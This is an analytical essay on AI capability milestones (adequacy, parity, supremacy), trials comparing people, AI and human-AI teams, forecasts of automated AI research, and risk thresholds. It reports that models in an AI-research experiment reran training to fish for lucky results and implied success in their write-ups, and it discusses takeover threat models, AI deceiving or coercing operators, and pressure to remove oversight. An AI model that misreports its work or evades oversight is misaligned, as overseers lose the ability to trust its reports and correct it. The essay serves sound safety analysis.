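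Supremacy also differs from comparative advantage in scope, because it concerns one sector rather than who does what across a whole economy. Suppose a banana sells for three carrots, and Adam can grow either eight carrots or two bananas a day. A banana farm would have to pay him at least eight carrots a day to grow bananas worth six, so on a fixed budget it does better without him. Comparative advantage itself can therefore push people out of one sector and into another.

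Hendrickson concludes that we shouldn't fear machines doing everything while people have no jobs. That could be true even if AI research had reached supremacy. Narayanan (2026) similarly argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan, who leads a Princeton team that studies how to evaluate AI agents, takes the possibility of AI improving itself seriously, and expects people and AI to form a "co-superintelligence". AI would not have reached supremacy in any sector where that combination beat AI alone. So the disagreement with Cotra is about particular sectors, and whether coordination there will still take little enough time and effort to be worthwhile as AI gets faster.

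### Why Google DeepMind prefers another definition

Genewein and colleagues consider human obsolescence as a definition of superintelligence and measure performance by general intelligence score, whereas Cotra measures a sector's output. The choice matters because an intelligence score doesn't include people's wages. If the system can also ignore bad advice, and the test allows enough time for people to respond, a group of people can't lower its score. At worst, they add nothing, so this definition requires the system to score about the same with or without people, while Cotra's requires output to improve without them.

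A system can meet either standard without the other. Suppose an expert gives an AI one good idea a year. The expert still improves the AI's best work and so isn't obsolete, but a company might get more output by spending the expert's salary on computing instead. Or suppose unpaid volunteers send an AI suggestions that it can read and reject in a fraction of a second. The volunteers would be obsolete, but removing them wouldn't raise output.

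Genewein and colleagues give two reasons for keeping their main definition, which requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of experts. The first is that the obsolescence test sets a higher bar, potentially a much higher one, because people can use AI to increase their own abilities. A system might easily outperform all of those experts while a person using another powerful AI could still occasionally find a flaw in its work. That system would be a superintelligence under the main definition but would fail the obsolescence test, perhaps for many years.

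Their second reason is that the word "obsolescence" can mislead. Even if people could no longer add any cognitive work to a powerful system, they would still have to use it to produce things they find useful and worthwhile.

The first reason is about where to put the tier, and someone who wants a tier for the period after superintelligence arrives could see the higher bar as an advantage. The second reason applies to any version of the fourth condition, including supremacy. Specifying which human activities the condition covers would address it.

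### Workers, checkers, approvers and goal-setters

People can be "in the loop" in several ways, and removing them has different effects.

| Role | Example in a company that designs bridges | Does the condition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Calculates the load on each beam | Yes |
| Checker | Looks for errors in the AI's calculations | Yes, if the measure of output counts the harm from missed errors |
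| Approver | Must sign the design before building starts | Yes, with the same proviso |
| Goal-setter | Decides where a bridge is needed and how much safety is worth | No |

Workers are the simplest case. Someone can compare the designs with and without their contribution and see which are better.

Checkers and approvers both act on finished work, but an approver may not examine it. For example, a law might require an engineer to sign every design, and a busy engineer might sign them without reading them. The signatures would then add delay without catching errors, although they would identify someone to hold responsible.

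Output figures may also omit the harm that these people prevent. Suppose that checking lowers a sector's yearly output by 5% but prevents a disaster that would otherwise have a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would destroy the equivalent of 100 years of output. The expected yearly loss from the disaster is 10% of a year's output, twice the output lost to checking. Someone who counted only finished products would conclude that the sector had passed supremacy and should remove its checkers. Most years would seem to confirm this, because the disaster is rare.

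Cotra describes a similar choice for AI companies in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more on AI systems to help keep later systems safe. Checking everything those systems do will slow progress, but leaving them unchecked may give them the power to take over. She therefore thinks it is crucial to work out when people can trust the systems' output. Supremacy doesn't settle that question. It can show that checking now greatly reduces output, but people may still have good reason to check.

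The condition doesn't apply to goal-setters, because somebody has to decide what Y measures before results can be compared. If everyone who had a say in what counts as a good bridge disappeared, it would make no sense to ask whether the bridges had improved by their standards. An AI could predict what those people would have wanted, perhaps very accurately, but their wishes would still determine whether the prediction was right.

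Setting a goal can be hard to distinguish from doing the work. A client who asks for a blue bridge is setting a goal, and the AI can't be right that the client should prefer green. A client who demands thinner beams because they look elegant is stating a preference but also making a claim about engineering. If the bridge then fails, the client was wrong to override the AI. For a comparison, the evaluator has to list the decisions that people may still make when they are supposedly absent. Otherwise, a developer could describe a system as working alone even though a client corrected it every day.

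### Why Cotra chose AI research and AI production

The milestones could apply to any sector, including farming, medicines and finance. Cotra focuses on AI research and AI production because she expects them to determine how fast the other sectors move. AI production covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chip factories, the companies that equip them, and power plants. The six milestones in her title are three for AI research and three for AI production.

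AI research differs from most research because its product can do more of the same work. Cotra writes that when AI reaches parity in AI research, the field will effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands. Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude from empirical evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress.

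Progress speeds up if the amount of research AI can do grows faster than the amount needed for each new improvement. Suppose every improvement doubles the research AI can do. If the next improvement takes one and a half times as much research as the last, each one arrives in three-quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. If the next improvement takes three times as much research, each one takes 50% longer than the last, and progress slows down. Genewein and colleagues point out that the difference between such rates is hard to measure early on, and that the rates may change.

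Cotra expects the research milestones to lead to the production ones. AI systems that came out of very fast progress would probably learn new skills from far less data than current systems need. Those skills would include mining, making chips and controlling robots. After that, she thinks, AI production would mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Her dispute with Timothy B. Lee over robots and supply chains is largely about how long that would take.

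She considers supremacy in AI production the most extreme of the six. AI would have to master so many physical and scientific skills that people would be "worse than useless" at almost any physical goal whose success an outside observer could judge, such as launching something into space or mining ore. Every country would depend entirely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. The claim about militaries assumes that countries would deploy these systems, as well as that the systems would be capable enough. A country could keep people in command of its forces even after human command had become a disadvantage, though rivals that didn't would put it under pressure.

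### Forecasts for the six milestones

In April 2026, Cotra thought that adequacy in AI research was very close and might already have been reached. Tens of thousands of agents, writing what she calls "horrendous slop code", might over several years advance the field a little. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later (her median was early 2030), and supremacy within another year. Her median for parity in AI production was mid-2032, with adequacy earlier and supremacy later.

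People may not notice when AI reaches adequacy. As Cotra says, no company would hand its research over to AI when AI could only just keep it going. Parity has the same problem, since a company would lose a great deal by dismissing its researchers as a test.

Other forecasters use milestones that resemble hers but differ in whom they compare AI with. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is parity for a single job. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for it was mid-2028. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that there was at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark's test is whether a system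 could plausibly build its own successor without people. Passing it guarantees adequacy but not parity, because the system might take much longer than human researchers.

Newer evidence suggests that Cotra's April dates were too late. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, November 2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, where Cotra works. METR found that the company's AI capabilities had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. It judged that AI automation was probably the large majority of the reason the faster pace was continuing, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this.

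Cotra estimates that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her reasoning has several steps:

1. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better methods. If better methods explain the whole increase, researchers must be improving them about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
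2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed to maintain the pace keeps growing. By now it may be about ten times.

She calls the final figure very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. She adds that the speed-up is more like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside than giving each one a team of ten, because ten people don't get ten times as much done per hour as one. Hiring any number of people probably couldn't have achieved the same speed-up, which shows how much coordination can slow work even when everyone involved is human.

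A speed-up of this kind compares Y(H,A) with Y(H,0). It doesn't measure Y(0,A), so it can't show that AI has reached even adequacy. But it does reduce the share of the joint output that AI alone must exceed to reach parity. If AI makes the staff ten times as productive, the staff alone could do only a tenth of the labour that they and the AI now do together. AI alone would reach parity once it could do more than that tenth, though supremacy would still require it to do more than the staff and AI do together.

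The METR report was also the main reason the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, brought its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a stricter version of research parity, because it compares AI with the world's best researchers instead of a company's present staff. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029.

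Several of the group's simpler methods extend recent trends. One relies on the staff's own reports of how much AI helps them, which may be too optimistic, and gives mid-2028. Extrapolating AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

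## Testing whether people in the loop help or hurt

To find out whether people improve an AI's work, an evaluator has to compare people alone, AI alone, and both together on the same tasks. Researchers call each of these an "arm" of the trial. Many trials have no AI-alone arm, because the researchers only want to know whether an AI tool helps the people who use it.

### A trial with three arms

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A human checker then overrides ten of the answers. Six overrides make a right answer wrong, three correct a wrong one, and one replaces a wrong answer with another wrong answer. Together they score 90 − 6 + 3 = 87, so the checker has made the result worse.

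Suppose also that people working alone spend 15 minutes on each question and get 75 right, and that checking an AI's answer takes five minutes. People earn $40 an hour, and the AI costs ten cents a question.

| Arm | Right answers | Human time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 75 | 25 hours | $1,000 |
| AI alone | 90 | None | $10 |
| AI with a checker | 87 | 8 hours 20 minutes | $343 |

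The first and last rows show that the AI added 12 right answers and cut the cost by two-thirds, but the middle row shows that removing the checker would improve both figures further.

The checker repaired 30% of the AI's wrong answers and spoiled about 7% of its right ones. By the break-even formula given earlier, such a checker helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 18% of the time. The same checker would have slightly improved the work of an AI that got 80 answers right.

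A hundred questions are too few to be sure of this. Only nine overrides changed the score, and if good and bad overrides were equally likely, at least six of the nine would be bad about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 questions and the same rates, 60 of 90 would be bad, and at least that many would be bad by chance only about once in a thousand trials.

The arms should also have equal budgets. If the checker had raised the score to 93, each extra right answer would have cost about $111. In the AI-alone arm, the same money should be available for several attempts at each question, or for a second AI to review the first one's answers.

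*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, radiologists worked with an AI that sorted the scans by risk. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved or worsened the AI's results.

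This is strong evidence that the AI helped the radiologists. But no group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the AI did better with the radiologists than it would have alone. The published comparison would look the same whether the AI alone would have found 70% of the cancers or 85%.

Few hospitals would let an untested AI decide alone which women to call back. Researchers can safely get part of the answer by recording what the AI would have decided before a radiologist sees the scan, then comparing that decision with the woman's later diagnosis.

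### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the experiments that did include all three arms. The search found 5,126 papers, and the 74 that met the criteria described 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments had several conditions, so the analysis uses 370 separate results.

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. They compared each human-AI combination with the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. The combinations did worse on average (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, an average combination scored at about the 41st percentile of the scores of the better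 one working alone.

Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better working alone.

The average hides a sharp split:

| Results included | *g* against the better one alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People stronger than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
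| AI stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Deciding between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The most important figure for the ladder's fourth condition is −0.54, which compares people and AI together with AI alone in cases where AI was already ahead of people. The overall figure also includes cases where people were ahead, to which the condition doesn't apply.

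In one set of experiments, adding people to an AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. The AI alone was 73% accurate on both. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the combination was 69% accurate, worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the combination was 90% accurate, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they studied, so poor judgement about when to trust the AI would directly lower the score.

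They explain the contrast between deciding and creating differently. Writing a report or making a picture includes routine parts that an AI can fill in while a person supplies the ideas. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. Their average was positive, but too uncertain to conclude much from.

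The method is slightly biased against human-AI teams. Suppose people alone, AI alone and the team all have a true accuracy of 80%. Each measured score will land a little above or below 80% by chance, and the analysts compare the team with whichever of the other two scored higher. On average, the team will seem worse even though it is just as good. This bias could explain part of a small loss, but probably not a loss of half a standard deviation.

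A more serious limitation is that the experiments are old. Most predate the wide use of capable chatbots, and all predate agents that can work for hours. AI is now stronger than people at more tasks, which should make losses more common. But people also use it much more for writing, programming and design, and only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, where combinations did better.

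Results also varied greatly between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only some of the variation, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that many organisations overestimate how well their current systems work, and recommends that they run their own randomised tests of all three arrangements.

### Whether the people had a chance to learn

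In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues object that the experiments made people look like worse partners than they could be. They re-examined all 74 papers and found that a typical participant came for one session, had no practice, answered about 30 questions and never learned which answers were right. A person in that position can't work out when the AI is reliable. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants were shown the right answer after each question.

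The average result was slightly positive (*g* = 0.12) when participants got this feedback and negative (−0.17) when they didn't. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. One plausible reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, unless the user has seen similar explanations turn out to be wrong.

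This evidence is suggestive but weak. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 of the 370 results, and its range of uncertainty includes zero. No experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

What people learn also matters. In three studies with data for each question, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when the task gave them useful signals. In the invented trial, a checker who learned to accept all the AI's answers would raise the team's score from 87 to 90, but would still cost $333 and add nothing to the AI's own score. To beat the AI, the checker would have to learn which answers to reject.

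Outside the laboratory, professionals have years of practice, which favours Berger and colleagues' view. But professionals often get feedback late or not at all. A manager who rejects an AI's plan, for example, rarely learns how it would have turned out.

### How chess teams lost their advantage

Chess has had human-computer teams for longer than most fields. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both players could consult a computer. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but that they drew this match 3–3 because the computers cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

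In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and computers. According to Kasparov, human-computer teams dominated even the strongest computers, and a strong player with a weak laptop beat Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs won the tournament using three computers at once. Kasparov concluded that their skill at directing the machines mattered more than the chess knowledge of the grandmasters they beat.

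So people were still improving the results eight years after a computer had beaten the best human player. An evaluator who had compared people against computers in 1997, without also testing them together, might have declared human players useless far too early.

By April 2026, the situation had reversed. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that unaided computers would "crush" human-computer teams at winning as many games as possible per dollar. The change is hard to date exactly because today's best programs draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of computer tournaments use unbalanced openings to produce winners. When nearly every game is a draw, a small human contribution, good or bad, doesn't show in the results.

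Chess is also unusually easy for machines to practise. A program can play millions of games and learn the result of each immediately, which nobody can do with drug trials or court cases. So we can't use the time between beating the champion and beating the teams to predict how long the same step will take in medicine or research.

### Newer trials in medicine and software

Several recent medical experiments have included AI working alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors on diagnosing written cases. Access to GPT-4 made little difference to their scores. The median was 76% for doctors who could use it and 74% for those with only their usual resources, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

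AI performance dropped even more when the users were members of the public. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong in medical scenarios. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5%, no better than a control group without the models.

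However, the AI working alone received the complete scenario in writing, an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. A real patient has to notice the symptoms and decide which to mention, and without that information the AI would have nothing to diagnose. The experiment is good evidence that people convey information poorly, but it doesn't show that medicine could work without their involvement.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined 40,762 diagnostic lists from doctors with those of five language models, across 2,133 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than single doctors, groups of doctors, single models and groups of models, because people and models tended to make different mistakes.

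Each doctor and each model in these groups gave an independent diagnosis, and a formula combined the diagnoses, so nobody could override the AI. Berger and colleagues describe gains from this kind of statistical combination as well documented, in contrast to the mixed record of people who see the AI's answer before deciding.

Simple arithmetic shows why this works and when it would stop working. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy, two doctors each manage 80%, and all their errors are independent. A majority vote of the three is right 92.8% of the time, so the doctors help even though each is less accurate than the AI. If the AI improves to 97%, the same vote is right only 95% of the time. Once the AI's accuracy passes about 94%, it does better alone than in a vote with these two doctors. A larger group of doctors could still help, but it would cost more, and the doctors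 would have to keep making different mistakes from one another.

The best-known trial in software found the opposite. METR (2025) randomly decided when experienced open-source developers could use AI on their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tests AI alone on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the human developers' automatic tests in 38% of attempts, but METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that a project could have accepted unchanged. Even code that passed the tests often had poor documentation or too few tests of its own. At the standard these projects required, people alone did best, people with AI were slower, and AI alone produced nothing acceptable among the submissions reviewed.

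The order might have changed if the AI had written a first draft and developers had then repaired it. METR roughly estimated that repairing each submission would take 42 minutes on average, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours for the whole task. But METR's reviewers made this estimate by comparing the AI's code with the finished human version, which a developer starting the task wouldn't have.

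These results apply to the AI of early 2025, and the trial has become hard to repeat. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's explanation that more developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. If the developers who benefit most from AI stay away, the trial will underestimate how much it helps.

Evaluators can still test for supremacy, because only parity requires a people-alone arm. But they need an AI-alone arm, and comparing one human-AI team with another can't replace it. In a pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This measures how much better the tool has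 become, but not whether the people helped, because a better AI would speed up the team even if the person contributed nothing.

METR has also compared the cost of AI and people working separately on AI research tasks. The Decoder reports that METR drew only a hypothetical curve for the two working together, which outperforms either alone if people make good choices about when to use the AI. That assumption is worth testing, because in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people often chose badly when the AI was the stronger partner.

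### Whether people can be removed from AI research

Cotra expects supremacy first in AI research, and several groups have tried leaving AI to do parts of that research alone. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In that method, called SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours on the specialised chips that train AI and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

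Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%, and most of the improvement seemed to come from older methods that Sol had copied. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models nevertheless implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. They had repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described the repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. A human checker was very valuable here, because anyone who trusted the write-ups would have adopted a useless method.

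Newer models that probably knew the SDPO paper from their training still didn't match it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. So besides lacking ideas, the models had trouble carrying out one that people had already shown to work.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a broader test. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on AI, and chips for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

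The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. The authors gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

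Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were too poor for this to have changed the verdicts, and they plan to test newer models.

The agents had other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. The agents added caveats when they should have started again. A person might have rescued the project by spending an hour on the second day telling an agent to change direction. An experimental arm with that much human help would show how little human work is still needed, which is more useful to know than whether any is needed.

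Anthropic has measured how people and AI divide its research. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 and collaborated on more than 90%. It didn't work fully autonomously in any part that Anthropic measured.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured the share of its internal AI research and development that Claude leads. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 specific types. Claude investigated how staff did each type, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, the AI does most of a task from general instructions while people only supervise, and at level 5 it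 needs no human involvement. Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February.

A model from the same family is an odd choice of judge because it might share the rated model's mistakes about how much that model contributed. Even if the ratings are right, they show who did the work, not how good the work would have been under other arrangements. At level 4, Claude would "lead" the task whether the supervisor rescued every project or approved everything unread.

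The scale of the work suggests that people already check very little of it directly. Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents are working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. According to IT之家, automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 conversations a week, and only the 50 or so most urgent go to human reviewers. Anthropic could measure what the reviewers add by randomly varying which agents get human attention and comparing the results.

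Claude's research judgement is also improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of how well Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment failed at a similar task, though they had to keep choosing good next steps for six days, which is harder than choosing one.

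In September 2026, METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on research tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. Given this assessment and the failed experiments, a company probably could not have removed its researchers in late 2026 without a large loss. However, newer models have since overtaken those tested in the experiments, so the experiments are weaker evidence about 2027.

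### From single tasks to a whole sector

Even if AI clearly did better without people on one research task, that wouldn't establish supremacy in AI research. Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into six categories with over sixty tasks, and rates how far current AI automates each one. Suppose a sector has sixty essential tasks, and people make the results worse in 57 of them, but AI can't do the other three. Taking people out of the 57 would raise output, but taking them out of all sixty would stop the sector, so it wouldn't even have reached adequacy.

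The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose an AI alone does each project 5% less well than a team, but finishes ten times as many because it never waits for a person. If twenty of its projects are worth more than two of the team's, the sector could gain from removing people even though they improved every project they worked on.

Single-task trials also tend to use easily graded tasks, which suit AI best. Kirgis and colleagues point out that agents have already beaten human experts at improving a fixed measurement, such as the training speed of a small language model. Fewer trials include deciding which question to study or when to abandon an approach.

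Errors also spread from one task to the next, which a trial of a single task can't measure. Suppose one in ten of an AI's findings is false, and each new project relies on five earlier findings. Then about 59% of projects will rest entirely on true findings. If people catch and discard half of the false findings, the share rises to about 76%. A trial that graded each finding separately would measure the errors people caught but not the benefit to later projects.

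Records of everyday work can't fully replace a trial. METR's staff saw internal evidence while preparing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but they still found several plausible interpretations for much of the most sensitive material. People and AI worked together on nearly everything, so it is hard to say afterwards what either would have done alone.

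A direct test would start two research programmes with the same computing power and give them the same total budget for a year. One would use its usual staff and AI, and the other would use AI alone and spend the salary money on more computing. Outside evaluators would then compare the models they produced. This would be very expensive, and leaving AI to build more powerful AI without supervision is dangerous. A company could start more safely by randomly assigning small projects to run with or without staff for a month, while keeping the ability to stop them. Later projects could then build on the results.

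## Using tiers to think about risk thresholds

Even if a trial showed that people made an AI's results worse, that wouldn't be enough reason to remove them, because they might also be preventing a rare disaster. A capability tier doesn't measure that risk. But each of the ladder's four conditions makes a different kind of harm easier, so a tier can help identify which risks to examine before anyone sets a limit on them.

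### The risk that each condition suggests

Wide task coverage can increase the risks of misuse and job loss. A system that can do most cognitive tasks can do many that a fraudster or terrorist would otherwise have to learn or pay someone to do. It also lets employers replace staff in many professions at once, which leaves those workers with fewer other office jobs to move to.

Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* lists twelve such harms, from mass surveillance to computer viruses that evolve by themselves, and suggests three questions to ask about each. Would very capable AI allow it in a way, or on a scale, that wasn't possible before? Would anyone benefit from it? Would existing institutions prevent it? The worst case is when the answer to the first two questions is yes and the answer to the third is no.

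Only one of these questions is about capability. For example, AI can write thousands of convincing forged invoices, and criminals would benefit, but companies could agree to phone a known number before paying any new supplier. That would reduce the risk without changing the AI or its tier.

As AI systems gain physical ability, people lose a check on them. While people still run the power stations and repair the chips, an AI that killed everyone would soon shut down too. Cotra makes this point in Planned Obsolescence, but she also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. They might persuade or coerce some people into building whatever they lacked. This dependence therefore protects better against extinction than against a takeover, and Cotra argues that nobody should wait for a self-sufficient AI population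 before putting safety measures in place. People also need to notice that something is wrong before they can act as a check, and power station workers who are still paid on time have no obvious reason to stop working.

An AI with beyond-human ability might make plans that people can't check. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) quotes Cotra's comparison to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has to choose an adult to run it. Interviews, work trials and references may not help, because a dishonest candidate can do well in all of them.

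Some beyond-human tasks don't carry this risk. Hardly anyone could have read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but computers checked them in under half an hour. There is no such check for a strategy for winning a war. An evaluator concerned with this risk should therefore pay most attention to what a system can do in fields where results are hard to verify.

Supremacy points to pressure to remove oversight, because at that stage oversight costs performance.

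### When oversight costs performance

Suppose two companies start with equal sales. One pays people to approve its AI's decisions and grows by 10% a year. The other has dropped the approvals and grows by 20%. After ten years, the first company has only about 30% of their combined sales, so most of the business runs without oversight even though that company kept its approvals. Keep the Future Human predicts that this kind of competition will push company bosses and military commanders to delegate more and more, until their role is little more than clicking "yes, go ahead".

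AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out a similar worry as an argument in five steps:

1. AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore probably give them most of the decisions in which competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to take other decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they will be good at manipulating situations.
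4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people don't control the future, it will be bad by human values.

AI Impacts adds that the argument may work whether AI thinks better, costs less or works faster than people. The argument therefore closely matches supremacy, since people with good judgement can still lower a sector's output by being slow or expensive.

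The claim about competence is true of chess but not of many other things. For example, an AI company in late 2026 probably couldn't have removed its researchers without a large loss. If Cotra's forecasts are right, the claim will become true of one sector after another, starting with AI research.

The evidence is mixed on whether people will then hand over their decisions. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading AI company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which their models misbehaved. Regulation can remove the pressure. If it required both companies in the example to keep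 their approvers, neither would lose ground to the other. Such a rule is much harder to arrange between rival armies, which have no common regulator.

The step about AI taking decisions for itself requires systems that both could and would try to do so. The argument could still hold without this step, because people might voluntarily give most decisions to AI.

The claim that people would then lose control is more doubtful. AI Impacts' own main counterargument is that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far better than they are, even when it makes many "decisions" on their behalf. For example, a driver still chooses the destination when a navigation app chooses every turn. Control depends on whether people can still change the goal or stop the system, and the number of decisions they make is a poor measure of that.

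But supremacy does make the system harder to stop. In the invented figures given earlier, switching off the AI in a sector past supremacy would reduce output from 400 with AI alone to 10 with people alone, a loss of 97.5%. If the sector grew food, people could still switch the AI off but wouldn't dare to. A navigation app doesn't give its maker any hold over drivers because they can read the road signs if it fails. A society that wanted to keep control past supremacy would need a similar fallback, such as enough trained people and older machinery to get by for a while.

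The last step depends on what the AI systems are trying to do. *Keep the Future Human*, though pessimistic about nearly everything else, allows that a world full of powerful AI that nobody controls might turn out well for people. A safer conclusion is that people could no longer correct a bad outcome.

So the argument is a good reason to expect pressure on oversight after supremacy, but it doesn't show that oversight will fail. That depends on law, competition, and how well people can manage with the AI switched off.

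### Schemes that attach risks to levels

Morris and colleagues designed their levels partly for risk assessment. They expect most harm below the Expert level to come from what people do with AI, whether by accident or on purpose. At Expert, machines could replace workers in more and more industries, though some earlier risks, such as the AI doing a task incorrectly, would probably shrink. They think existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future, are most likely to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. For example, a system that outperformed its operators at a wide range of tasks might deceive them to achieve a badly specified goal.

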